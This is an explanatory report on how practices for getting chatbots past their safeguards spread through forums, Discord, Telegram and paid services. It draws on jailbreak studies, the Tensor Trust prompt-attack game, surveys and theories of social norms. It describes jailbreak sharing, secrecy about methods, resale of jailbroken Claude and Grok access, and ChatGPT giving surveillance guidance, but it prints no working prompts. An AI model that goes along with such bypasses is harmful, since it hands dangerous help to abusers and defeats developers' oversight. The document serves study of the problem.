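# How norms for circumventing AI safeguards spread through user communities

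## What AI safeguards are, and what makes a practice a social norm

An AI safeguard is any measure a company uses to limit what its chatbot will do for users. A chatbot may decline to write malware, for example, or to produce hate speech. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some users have gathered on forums, chat servers and websites to trade ways around safeguards and to make fun of chatbots' refusals. How this practice spreads from one user to the next, and why some groups come to treat it as normal or even admirable, are mostly questions about people. Answering them still requires understanding what the safeguards are and what social scientists mean by a norm.

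### Safeguards, refusals and bypasses

Developers can train the model itself to decline certain requests. People rate sample answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kinds of answers they preferred. Developers often add safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Safeguards also include usage terms, which list what customers may not ask for. A developer can close the account of someone who breaks them.

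These measures do not all apply to the same requests. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time and had the company's model GPT-4 generate 30 questions of each kind. They reviewed the questions by hand and put them to six models. Without any tricks, five of the six models answered between 41% and 60% of the questions on average. They tended to decline questions about illegal activity but were much more willing to answer those about political lobbying or legal opinions. A user in 2023 could therefore break the usage policy repeatedly without being refused. Developers have since added protection. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the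 models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A refusal is a response in which the system declines all or part of a request. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, as when a chatbot won't tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. The result need not be harmful, since the nurse could use a jailbreak to get the answer she was wrongly refused. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) instead counts any conversation that produces harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended. That definition excludes the nurse's case but includes a user who gets a toxic answer by accident.

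How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or an app. The developer can retrain it or add a classifier, and every user gets the change at once. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, the success rate fell below one in ten for about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested. They inferred that the company had added a safeguard without announcing it.

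The developer of a downloadable model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and people run copies on their own machines. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot change the existing copies. It also cannot see what people ask those copies, and it has no user accounts to close. Some downloadable models never had much protection. Dolly, which Databricks released in April 2023, answered 86% of the same prohibited questions without a jailbreak. Others are trained to refuse, but someone removes the refusals and shares an "uncensored" copy. Only the law, conscience or other people can restrain the user of such a copy.

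### What people do and what people approve of

Social psychologists distinguish two meanings of "norm" that everyday usage combines. A descriptive norm is what others in a group actually do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls these the "is" and the "ought". People follow descriptive norms because common behaviour looks like evidence of what works, and injunctive norms because others may praise or punish them. In the paper's field experiments on littering, people followed whichever norm the researchers had drawn their attention to.

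Both kinds of norm work through people's beliefs, which can be wrong. *Behavioral contagion on social media*, a study of why people disclose personal information online, distinguishes how common a behaviour is from how common people think it is, since the two can differ considerably. It also notes that many people think organ donation is noble but far fewer register as donors, so what people approve of can differ from what they do. The reverse could be true of safeguards, with many users bypassing them while assuming that most people would disapprove.

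The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, builds a stricter concept out of these materials. A social norm in her sense has three parts:

- *Empirical expectations*: people believe that enough of the relevant group follows the rule.
- *Normative expectations*: people believe that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't.
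- *Conditional preference*: people prefer to follow the rule on condition that they hold both of those expectations.

People differ in how many others must follow a practice before they join in, and this number is called a person's threshold. One user might join in after seeing a handful of others do so, another only after concluding that nearly everyone does. *Let's (not) get together!*, a study of social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, uses the term "reference network" for the people whose conduct and opinions matter to a given choice. One chatbot user's reference network may be a forum, while another's may be a group of colleagues.

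The condition distinguishes social norms from conventions and moral norms. A convention, such as a greeting or a signalling code, needs only the empirical expectation, because once others use the code, anyone who wants to communicate has reason to use it too. People hold to moral norms whatever others do. Bicchieri notes that people accept "nobody else pays" as a reasonable defence for not paying one's dues, but don't accept a similar excuse for an atrocity.

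She also uses game theory to show why expectations matter so much, and her payoffs fit a situation that could arise in a jailbreak community. Suppose two members of a private chat server know the same working method. Each would most like to be the only one to post it on a big public site and get the credit. But a public post lets the developer find and patch the method, so each would rather that neither of them posts it than that both do. The table ranks the outcomes for one member, from best to worst, before and after the group develops a norm against posting in public. The rankings are Bicchieri's, applied here to an invented example.

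| This member | The other member | Without the norm | With the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps quiet | keeps quiet | second | best |
| posts | keeps quiet | best | third |
| keeps quiet | posts | worst | worst |
| posts | posts | third | second |

Without the norm, each member does better by posting, whatever the other does, so both post and get their third-best outcome. With the norm, a lone poster faces ridicule or expulsion, so posting is the better choice only if the other member posts too. It is then stable for both to keep quiet or for both to post. The outcome depends on what members expect of each other, so a norm that seems secure can collapse quickly once they stop believing that others follow it.

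Bicchieri predicts that people will do what they believe their group expects, even when they privately disagree. A rule can therefore survive even though most people who follow it dislike it, because each person keeps quiet and assumes that the others comply because they approve. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Not everyone would call the result a norm. Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors proposed a rival definition in 2013, which appears in the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). On their view, a norm exists only if a significant share of the group has attitudes that support the rule and a significant share knows this. If most members of a forum privately find jailbreaking childish but assume everyone else admires it, the forum could have a norm under Bicchieri's definition but not under theirs. Bicchieri's definition seems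 more useful for predicting what a member will do next, since mistaken beliefs about the group can affect behaviour just as correct ones can. But private attitudes matter a great deal for predicting how the group would react if members learned what the others really think.

### Four things that look alike on a screen

A forum full of jailbreak posts could reflect a habit that many people happen to share, a norm that approves of bypassing safeguards, a norm against reporting or criticising it, or easy access to methods. Each explanation requires different evidence, but people often treat them as one phenomenon.

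A survey finding that a third of chatbot users had tried a bypass would show that the behaviour is common, but not that it is a social norm. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does and hardly anyone would stop doing on learning that the neighbours had stopped. If users bypass safeguards because refusals get in their way, and would continue whatever other people did or thought, they share a habit. Researchers can test this by changing what users believe about others and seeing whether their behaviour changes. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, describe doing this with short hypothetical scenarios that vary what the people in them do and approve of, then recording whether respondents' choices change.

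If a community had a norm approving of bypassing safeguards, the results of that test would shift, and members would believe that others bypass safeguards and consider it right. Researchers can measure these beliefs by asking members about them and paying for accurate guesses. On the forum, members would praise people who bypass safeguards, and people who accept a refusal would lose some standing. If members merely think that nobody minds bypassing, the group has removed a penalty but put no pressure on anyone to bypass, which falls short of a norm by Bicchieri's definition.

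A norm against reporting or criticising jailbreaks is separate from a norm in favour of using them, since someone with no interest in jailbreaks may still feel that telling the developer about one is a betrayal. Such a norm is hard to detect because it produces silence, which has many possible causes. Bicchieri points out that when nobody does something, an observer cannot tell whether a rule against it is the reason without finding out what people believe and expect. The best evidence comes from the rare members who do object or report, and from what happens to them afterwards. Shen and colleagues found related evidence on Discord, a chat platform organised into separate servers, where some users asked others not to spread jailbreaks to public sites in case someone detected them. These requests show that some members wanted a rule of secrecy, but not whether the rest felt bound by it.

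Availability is the easiest of the four to check, since anyone can search, but it is the weakest evidence of approval. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks from 14 sources over one year. Some collections exist because developers and researchers want them for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Some of them wanted to observe the jailbreaks that circulate among ordinary users, and some reused existing material. The same text can appear in a forum thread for people who want to get around safeguards and in the test set of a company that wants to strengthen them.

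The distinction has practical consequences. Telling people that few others jailbreak might weaken a norm, and it would do nothing to a habit.

### A newcomer reads a forum

Ana, a hypothetical novelist, asks a hosted chatbot for a scene in which a pharmacist poisons her husband. She wants a dinner filled with dread, without a recipe for the poison. The chatbot refuses, which is a false positive. Irritated, Ana searches online for the wording of the refusal and finds a forum.

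When a user first opens a page describing a way around a safeguard, she learns that the method exists, but her beliefs about other people don't change. If she then reads dozens of posts reporting that it worked, she concludes that many people use it. This belief is an empirical expectation, and she forms it readily because the situation is new to her. People tend to rely on what others do in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations, according to *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals*, a paper on conservation behaviour. She probably overestimates how common the practice is, because users who never ran into a refusal have no reason to post there.

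Next Ana reads the replies. Members complimented a clever post and made jokes when someone asked whether all this is a good idea. She concludes that people here approve of bypassing and look down on anyone who objects. Both beliefs are normative expectations, one about bypassing and the other about objecting. Before reading the thread, she would have felt slightly ashamed to try a bypass. Now her threshold has been met and she tries one, though her own opinion about whether chatbots should have limits may not have changed.

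If Ana had copied the method from the first page and left, no norm would have played a part. An outsider couldn't tell that case from one in which the replies influenced her. A researcher could separate the two by showing newcomers the method, with the replies for one group and without them for another, and comparing how many in each group said they would use it. In real life, a reader might also see the approval before the method, for example by arriving through a joke about refusals.

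### What forum data leave out

Most direct evidence about jailbreak communities comes from posts, and few members post. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 member accounts when Shen and colleagues studied it, and 183 accounts, or 1.4%, appear in their data as sources of jailbreaks. Others may have commented or asked questions, which the data would not include because the researchers extracted only prompts in a standard format. Even so, the great majority of members left little trace of what they thought. Across all the sources in the study, 79% of the accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. Readers like Ana, who may never register, are not in the data.

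Some places are also easier to study than others. The same researchers found their Discord servers through a public directory, inspected the 20 largest that matched the word "ChatGPT", and kept six. Their search missed smaller and unlisted servers, which may matter a good deal because Discord accounted for 42.9% of first sightings in *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that monitored several platforms for new jailbreaks. The requests for secrecy make this worse, because researchers are least likely to see the methods that members most want to protect.

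Chat logs fill part of the gap, since they record what people type when they have no audience. Creo and colleagues assembled 2.2 million conversations and classed about 5% of them as jailbreak attempts. Their label depends on software that scores how toxic the user's messages are. This method would miss a politely worded bypass, and it might well count a user as an attacker for pasting in an abusive email and asking for help answering it. The 5% is therefore best read as a rough measure of hostile-sounding conversations. Some of the logs were also not fully private, because they come from a site where people chose to share their chats and from events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

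Bicchieri's account of norms depends on people's expectations, which neither the posts nor the logs measure. A log of Ana's evening would show that she tried a bypass and whether it worked, but not how many other people she thought were doing the same or what she expected them to say if she told them. Bicchieri's own examples are greetings, cooperation and honour codes, and Cialdini and colleagues watched people drop handbills. Their ideas plausibly extend to chatbot users, but these studies of jailbreaking did not set out to test that.

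## Where ways past safeguards are shared and how they travel

The most detailed study of how jailbreaks spread, first posted by Shen and colleagues in 2023, tracked related texts across Reddit, Discord and several websites during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. Some of those places have since closed, including the voting site JailbreakChat and Reddit's ChatGPT jailbreak forum, which Reddit banned in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Newer studies cover other platforms and kinds of misuse. They help show which parts of the 2023 route have lasted, but they seldom trace a text from one place to the next.

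### The route in 2023

The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts that people had written for chatbots and shared for others to use. They classified 1,405 of these (9%) as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who shared them had tagged them that way. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 shared at least one jailbreak.

| Platform | Sources | Who can read it | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
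| Reddit | 3 forums | anyone | 425 |
| Discord | 6 servers | people with an invitation link | 469 |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 sites | anyone | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 collections | anyone | 2 |

Users' own tags are a loose standard for what counts as a jailbreak. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted a larger download of the same dataset by hand and by keyword to get clean examples for training a jailbreak detector. They kept about 900 of 2,674 distinct prompts. They removed more than a thousand long role-play stories that users of the website FlowGPT had written to get explicit scenes and that nobody could reuse for a different request. A fair part of the jailbreak sharing counted in the 2023 figures was probably people swapping explicit fiction.

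To find related jailbreaks, Shen's team counted the single-character edits needed to turn each one into every other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, and a clustering algorithm sorted the linked texts into 131 groups. Shen's team calls these groups "communities", but they are groups of texts, and the people who wrote them may never have met.

About nine in ten of the groups contained fewer than nine texts, shared on average by two accounts in two places over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suspect that people passed on the jailbreaks that worked and dropped the rest. This is plausible, but these averages can't establish it, because a group with more texts will nearly always have more accounts and last longer.

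The larger groups of jailbreak prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord. The earliest appeared on a Reddit prompt-sharing forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord servers about a month later. Websites tended to come last, on average 23 days after the first sighting on Reddit or Discord. This order began to break down in September 2023. From then until the study ended, websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks, and two of the newest large groups appeared only on FlowGPT.

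Twenty-eight accounts refined and shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. Five jailbreaks got answers to over 95% of the prohibited questions from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

### From a private chat to a paid service

A bypass begins in a user's conversation with a chatbot, perhaps after a refusal or out of boredom. Apart from the user, only the developer of a hosted model can see this step, and the developer may not notice anything unusual in its records.

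Testing is nearly as hard to observe, but an online game gives a rare view of it. In Tensor Trust, which researchers released in 2023, each player guards an imaginary bank account with written instructions to a language model and tries to write messages that get the models guarding other accounts to open them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the game's full database in *What Victims Take Away*. Players ran 26% of the 563,349 recorded attacks against their own accounts or in a practice area. Some of these attacks were checks on a defence, so the figure doesn't measure rehearsal alone. It does suggest that people who share a working text have often discarded others first, which forum readers don't see.

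Posting is the first step that outsiders can watch, though how much they see depends on the platform. They can read an open Reddit forum but not other people's direct messages. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports that the security company Bitsight found jailbreak activity between July 2025 and July 2026 in forums, GitHub repositories, Telegram channels, direct messages and marketplace-style conversations. She gives no counts, so her list doesn't show where most of the sharing happens. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, the research group Open Measures found the activity mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram. Open Measures concentrates on fringe platforms, so it is likely to find activity there.

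Readers then vote and comment. Much of the discussion under the 2023 posts was about whether the method worked, so the comments served as reviews. JailbreakChat made this more systematic by letting logged-in users vote jailbreaks up or down and listing those with the most net votes first. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site and followed the votes on 76 jailbreaks from February to December 2023.

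Researchers estimated which jailbreaks people were using each day by assuming there were two types of user. A novice picks a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes so far, and an experienced user picks one with a probability proportional to how fast it is gaining votes. If one jailbreak has 300 votes and gained 2 today, while another has 100 and gained 18, a novice choosing between these two picks the first with a probability of 75%, and an experienced user picks the second with a probability of 90%. The researchers simulated these choices from real votes, and the most popular jailbreaks in the simulated sample changed over the year. The scores on the site don't show who copied a jailbreak, or how many people tried one without success and left without voting.

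Revising jailbreaks produces near-duplicates. Jailbreaks got longer over 2023, and their average length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. The timing suggests that people were adding to old texts to get them working again. Piet and colleagues found that jailbreaks changed slowly. A detector trained on the first month of jailbreaks missed 0.2% at first and 5.5% nine months later, so most later jailbreaks still resembled the early ones enough for it to catch them. Their sample exaggerates the continuity somewhat, because the same 76 texts from JailbreakChat make up about three-quarters of it. Outsiders can't tell from the near-duplicates who learned from whom, since two people may make the same edit independently.

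### Why people copy some texts and not others

Copies on other sites are easy to find if the wording survives, but it is harder to tell why people copied it. The game Tensor Trust offers better evidence on this than the forums. It showed each player a log of every attack on their account, with the full text, the model's reply and the result. Chen and colleagues compared the attacks that players received with similar attacks that were circulating at the same time but had never reached them. Within a week, players had reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, against 0.03% of the matched attacks. The adjusted gap stayed between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points across four versions of the analysis.

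In some attacks, the model began its reply with the winning phrase but then added more text, which the game scored as a failure. Players reused these near misses about as rarely as outright failures, even though most of the replies read like successes. Players seem to have copied the attacks that won. People who were already attacking others did most of the copying, and newcomers did little. Of the successful attacks in which the model granted access directly, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had first seen when someone used it against them.

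Unlike users of a jailbreak forum, the game's players were overcoming each other's instructions rather than a company's safeguards. The rules also allowed and rewarded attacks, so players didn't have to wonder whether others would approve. The 10% figure therefore suggests how readily a working text spreads when copying is effortless and carries no risk of disapproval.

People on public sites get poorer feedback about what works, and methods that no longer work stay posted. Bitsight's researchers found jailbreaks from 2023 still in circulation, including one on a hacking forum. In a pilot round for *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), ChatGPT frequently refused phrases familiar from the 2023 collection. A count of publicly posted jailbreaks therefore overstates how many work.

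### Selling the result

In the last step, customers no longer have to handle a jailbreak themselves. Shen and colleagues saw this begin in 2023, when users of prompt-sharing websites started offering models bundled with jailbreaks as a service, while Reddit and Discord increasingly became places to advertise.

By 2026 criminals were selling tools and services built on jailbroken AI models. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim who built a commercial tool for probing computer systems on jailbroken versions of Anthropic's Claude. Three days after that report, *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a cybercriminal community had begun to test the method and share it for free. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that a different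 seller resold jailbroken access to xAI's chatbot, Grok. That service had a public price page with five tiers, and Google listed it in its search results.

Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos found a seller on a hacking forum promoting a subscription to an "uncensored" AI service as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude.

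At this stage an outsider can often see the shop, the price and the seller's promises. The jailbreak is hidden again, because the seller has good reason to conceal what customers are paying for. These individual cases don't show how many people buy. But selling does change who can take part, because a buyer needs no skill and no contact with the people who found the method.

### What secrecy says about a group's norms

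Jailbreaks that started on Discord took longer to reach other platforms. One group of texts took 142 days to reach Reddit and 109 days to reach websites, where the average lag was 23 days. Shen and colleagues concluded that the delay might be deliberate, because some Discord members had asked others to keep jailbreaks off public sites.

The people making these requests don't sound ashamed, since they had just shown the method to a server full of strangers. They wanted to keep it from the developer but assumed other members would use it. The requests are therefore evidence of an injunctive norm against public posting, and indirect evidence that members saw nothing wrong with the bypass. The requests also imply some distrust, since there would be little need to ask if everyone already kept the method private.

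The long delay fits equally well with a rule that most people followed until somebody broke it and with a text that few people cared about, so it doesn't settle whether other members felt bound by the requests. It is also evidence from only one group of texts. The members' fear was reasonable, because a defender who can read an attack can usually respond to it. In Tensor Trust, players who returned within a week of a break-in changed their defence after 78% of the break-ins. Similar attacks then succeeded less often against those players, by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

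People also hide to protect themselves. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied posts from June to November 2025: 282,154 from 4chan threads about making sexual images of real people without their consent, and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit forums devoted to sexual AI content. Much of the activity on 4chan involved downloadable image models, which need no jailbreak. But Grok accounted for about 13% of the mentions of models, and the researchers took this as a sign that jailbroken general-purpose systems mattered too. Long-standing members wrote 8% of the 4chan posts but made 34% of the references to one encrypted messaging app. Some of them cited American law as their reason for moving there.

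Once a developer has patched a method, the two motives should lead to different behaviour. A member who was guarding the method no longer has a reason to keep quiet, but one who is worried about prosecution still does. Silence about a bypass is poor evidence of what a group thinks of bypassing, because it may reflect loyalty to the group or fear of the police. Medeiros and her co-authors could see pointers to the private groups but not what people did inside them.

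### A Telegram group that moves between products

Emanuel Maiberg, a journalist at the technology news site 404 Media, had followed one such channel, a Telegram group, for "a couple of years" when he wrote about it, according to the Pixel Envy blog post *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*. Its members look for workarounds in AI products and use them mostly to make images that harass and humiliate women. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, also cites Maiberg's reporting that Telegram users trade tips for producing such images. The group's members had long been doing similar things with other companies' tools when large numbers of sexualised pictures from Grok shocked the public around the start of 2026.

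This Telegram group is organised differently from most of the places on the 2023 map. Its members come together because they want the same kind of picture, whereas members of a forum like r/ChatGPTJailbreak share an interest in one product's limits. If one company strengthens its safeguards, the Telegram members lose a method but keep the group and the habit of asking each other what to try next. Maiberg observes that some companies prevent the abuse better than others, so a developer's efforts still affect how much of it happens on its own product. His account can't show how large or how typical such groups are, but it does suggest that studies of a single chatbot would miss part of what keeps the practice going, because members carry their skills and expectations from one product to the next.

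### What two million conversations add

Creo and colleagues drew 2.2 million conversations from six public collections and scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful attempt if the model's side did too. This gave 73,941 failed attempts and 36,288 successful ones.

They then asked whether breaking the rules takes more skill than ordinary use. In a sample of about 104,000 conversations, they measured length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how far a compression program could shrink the text, and several other signs of complexity. They compared failed attempts, successful attempts and normal conversations using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from one set scores higher than a random item from another, minus the chance that it scores lower. Zero means that neither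 set tends to score higher.

The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016, and only three were larger than 0.15 in either direction. The largest, for length, was 0.20, or roughly a 60–40 split. The researchers conclude that users are stuck at a certain level of sophistication, perhaps because of the limits of human language and thought, and that claims of an endless arms race are exaggerated.

A simpler explanation is that the software mainly picks out people being crude, and crude messages are no more complicated than other messages. Shen and colleagues found that the jailbreaks people posted ran to 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, one and a half times the length of other shared prompts. The two results would conflict only if both studies were counting the same thing. Some invented cases show how the toxicity rule would probably sort conversations:

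| Conversation | Likely label |
|---|---|
| A user politely asks for help tracking an ex-partner, and the model explains how | normal |
| A user swears at the model over a broken spreadsheet, and it apologises | failed jailbreak |
| A novelist asks for a bully's abusive speech, and the model writes it | successful jailbreak |
| A user makes a dangerous demand full of insults, and the model calmly complies | failed jailbreak |

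The first and last rows are the serious ones, because the model gives dangerous help in both and the method records neither as a success. Such cases are easy to produce. A request for technical help with spying on people can be free of rude words, and so can the answer. Hussain gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance between March and May 2026, and it gave substantive guidance on 33 of them. It did so on 40 of another 55 that used jailbreak wording.

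The same weakness affects the study's most encouraging result. In WildChat, the only one of the six collections with dates over a long enough period, the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level while the toxicity of the model's replies dropped in June 2023 and mostly stayed down. Creo and his co-authors attribute the drop to OpenAI's model updates around then. That explanation fits, since an update directly changes the model's replies but not what people type. The drop is decent evidence that the updated models produced less offensive language, but weak evidence of how they handled polite requests for dangerous help. The steady toxicity of users' messages also doesn't show that jailbreaking had stopped spreading, because a new method written in civil language wouldn't raise it.

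### How many users take part

Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on what counts as taking part. The toxicity rule flagged about 5% of conversations. Piet's team searched part of WildChat, about 19,700 messages, for something much narrower: reusable jailbreaks that would work for many different requests. They hand-checked the 1,200 messages that had drawn a toxic reply from a test model and found 54 such jailbreaks, or about 0.3% of all the messages searched. Both figures count conversations or messages rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for many of them.

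The best figure for how many people try to get past chatbot refusals comes from Britain. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey from June and July 2024, which screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 adults and questioned those who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906 people in the final sample, 231 (25%) had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. The share was 28% among the 834 who answered the opening question about refusals. About 36% of adults were weekly users at the time, so roughly 9% of all adults had tried this, assuming that the people who completed the survey resembled those who dropped out.

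Most people in the survey had never had a chatbot refuse a request. Among those who had, about two-thirds tried to get past the refusal, which suggests that pushing back was already the usual response by mid-2024. Their reasons were evenly spread among entertainment, curiosity about the limits and wanting specific information. One person was writing a book with a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The researchers doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for this, since their question covers anyone who rephrased a request and tried again.

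The share of users who belong to a group that trades bypasses is unknown. Members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak in 2023 were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, who had passed 100 million within two months of its launch, but the membership count leaves out readers like Ana. The British survey covered whether people had tried to bypass safeguards and why, but not where they got the idea, so it doesn't distinguish people who copied a text from Discord from those who asked again more nicely.

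## How seeing others break a rule makes breaking it normal

People who see someone break a rule may conclude that breaking it is common, that it works, and that it goes unpunished. A forum post about a successful jailbreak supports all three conclusions if it has two hundred upvotes and its author still has an account. Each belief calls for a different remedy. A developer can patch the jailbreak so that it stops working, but would have to separately correct the impression that everyone is doing it.

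An experiment can separate the three beliefs by varying each one independently. Suppose researchers build a mock forum about an invented chatbot. Participants read there that either 5% or 60% of members have tried a bypass, that either 10% or 90% of attempts succeeded, and that the company has suspended either many of the accounts involved or none. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of the eight resulting versions, then give them an opportunity to try a bypass. The "60%" and "5%" readers will have seen the same mix of claims about success and suspensions. If more of the "60%" readers try a bypass, the belief that bypassing is common has an effect of its own.

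Every version has to state all three facts, because a reader who learns only that 60% of members have tried a bypass will probably assume that it works and that the company tolerates it.

In the best-known experiments on visible rule-breaking, researchers changed what passers-by saw and then had to infer how people interpreted it. The experiments took place in car parks, alleys and a national park, so their findings apply to chatbots only if people treat a chatbot's limits much as they treat other rules.

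### Litter on clean and dirty floors

Most people disapprove of littering even in places where it is common, so Cialdini and colleagues could use it to set the norm of what people do against the norm of what people approve of. In their first experiment, they put a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in a hospital garage and secretly watched what 139 returning drivers did. The garage had no bins, so drivers had to take the handbill with them or drop it. The researchers kept the floor clean for some two-hour periods and covered it with wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups for others. Some drivers also saw a stranger, who worked for the researchers, drop an identical handbill.

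| Share of drivers who littered | Clean floor | Littered floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger walked past | 14% | 32% |
| Stranger dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

When drivers saw the stranger litter, littering went up on the dirty floor and down on the clean one, so they weren't simply imitating the stranger. Cialdini and his co-authors argue that the falling handbill made drivers look at the floor, where they could see what most people did. A single piece of litter on a clean floor stands out as an exception.

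The drop from 14% to 6% could have been chance, so the researchers tried again at an amusement park. They gave handbills to 358 visitors who were about to turn onto a path that already had 0 to 16 handbills on it. The littering rate was 18% on the clean path, 10% when one handbill was on the ground, and about 40% on the most littered paths. This drop could also have been chance, so they ran a third experiment, in which they left fliers in the mailboxes of a women's dormitory and watched 484 residents. The littering rate was 10.7% on a clean floor, 3.6% when a piece of watermelon rind lay on it, and 26.7% when litter covered it. The drop from 10.7% to 3.6% was statistically reliable.

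Cialdini and colleagues reported that people littered less when a clean place had a single piece of litter in it. If that effect is reliable, it would be good news for developers, since one visible jailbreak among users who mostly respect safeguards might remind everyone of the rule. But the finding is disputed. When Bergquist and co-authors repeated the work in 2021, they also saw less littering in clean places than in dirty ones, but a single piece of litter increased littering. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021), in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing*, replied that this result fits poorly with other research on norms and with the replication's own study of what people were thinking. The original team had also suggested another explanation for the effect they found, which is that people may dislike someone who litters a clean place and want to avoid resembling that person.

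The difference between clean and dirty places has more support, though it doesn't appear everywhere. Crump, Nunes and Crossman (1977), in *The Effects of Litter on Littering Behavior in a Forest Environment*, prepared a picnic site on four successive Fridays, leaving it clean on two and scattering 60 pieces of litter on the other two. Visitors added less litter to the littered site. *The power of a bad example* (Dur and Vollaard, 2015), by contrast, describes a residential area where street cleaners came far less often to a randomly chosen part for three months. Some residents there began to clean up after themselves, but the tendency to litter more was stronger. Both reactions persisted for some time after the experiment ended, so removing the visible evidence may not restore the old behaviour at once.

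Signs of disapproval can outweigh evidence that many people litter. Cialdini's team noticed this by accident when the wind blew the litter in a garage against a wall, as if somebody had swept it there. Almost nobody littered that day, even after seeing a stranger do so. The researchers then tested the idea on 127 hospital visitors. After a stranger dropped a handbill, 45% of visitors littered when rubbish lay scattered about, and 18% did when the same rubbish lay in three neat piles. Both groups had equally good evidence that people littered there, but the piles suggested that somebody minded. They may also have suggested that somebody was around to complain, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

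Disapproval also seems to work in more situations. Across the three studies in *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing people's attention to disapproval of littering reduced it in both clean and dirty surroundings, even when they were no longer in the place where they had been reminded. Drawing attention to what others did had a much narrower effect.

### Four signs at the Petrified Forest

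People can also learn that rule-breaking is common without seeing it, for example from a warning. Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park were stealing an estimated ton or more of fossilised wood a month, and the park lamented the losses on prominent signs. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such signs might teach visitors that stealing was normal. Their study covered 2,655 visitors over five weeks. They put one of four signs at the start of each of three paths, laid 20 marked pieces of wood along each path, and counted the missing pieces two hours later. The table gives the published theft rates and the numbers of pieces they imply.

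| Message on the sign | Missing pieces | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have taken wood | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

The researchers concluded that drawing visitors' attention to past thefts was most likely to increase theft. But they didn't test a path without a sign, so they couldn't tell whether the message raised theft above its usual level or just reduced it less than the other three messages did.

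The fairest test of whether commonness matters compares the two signs about past visitors, one of which made theft seem common and the other rare. Theft was higher with the first sign (7.92% against 5.00%), but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The gap between the first sign and the plain prohibition is much larger, but those two signs differed in their pictures as well as their wording. The prohibition showed a thief's hand under a red bar, while the first sign showed three people stealing.

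The rates also count pieces of wood, so one family could have taken several of the 19. Overall, the study gives better support for a direct prohibition than for the claim that news of widespread theft increases theft.

### From graffiti to theft

In the garage and the park, people learned about others committing the same offence they could commit themselves. In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) ran six experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen to test whether seeing one rule broken leads people to break a different one. For the littering tests, they attached a flyer from a nonexistent sportswear shop to people's bicycles or cars. For the theft tests, they left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox with a five-euro note visible inside.

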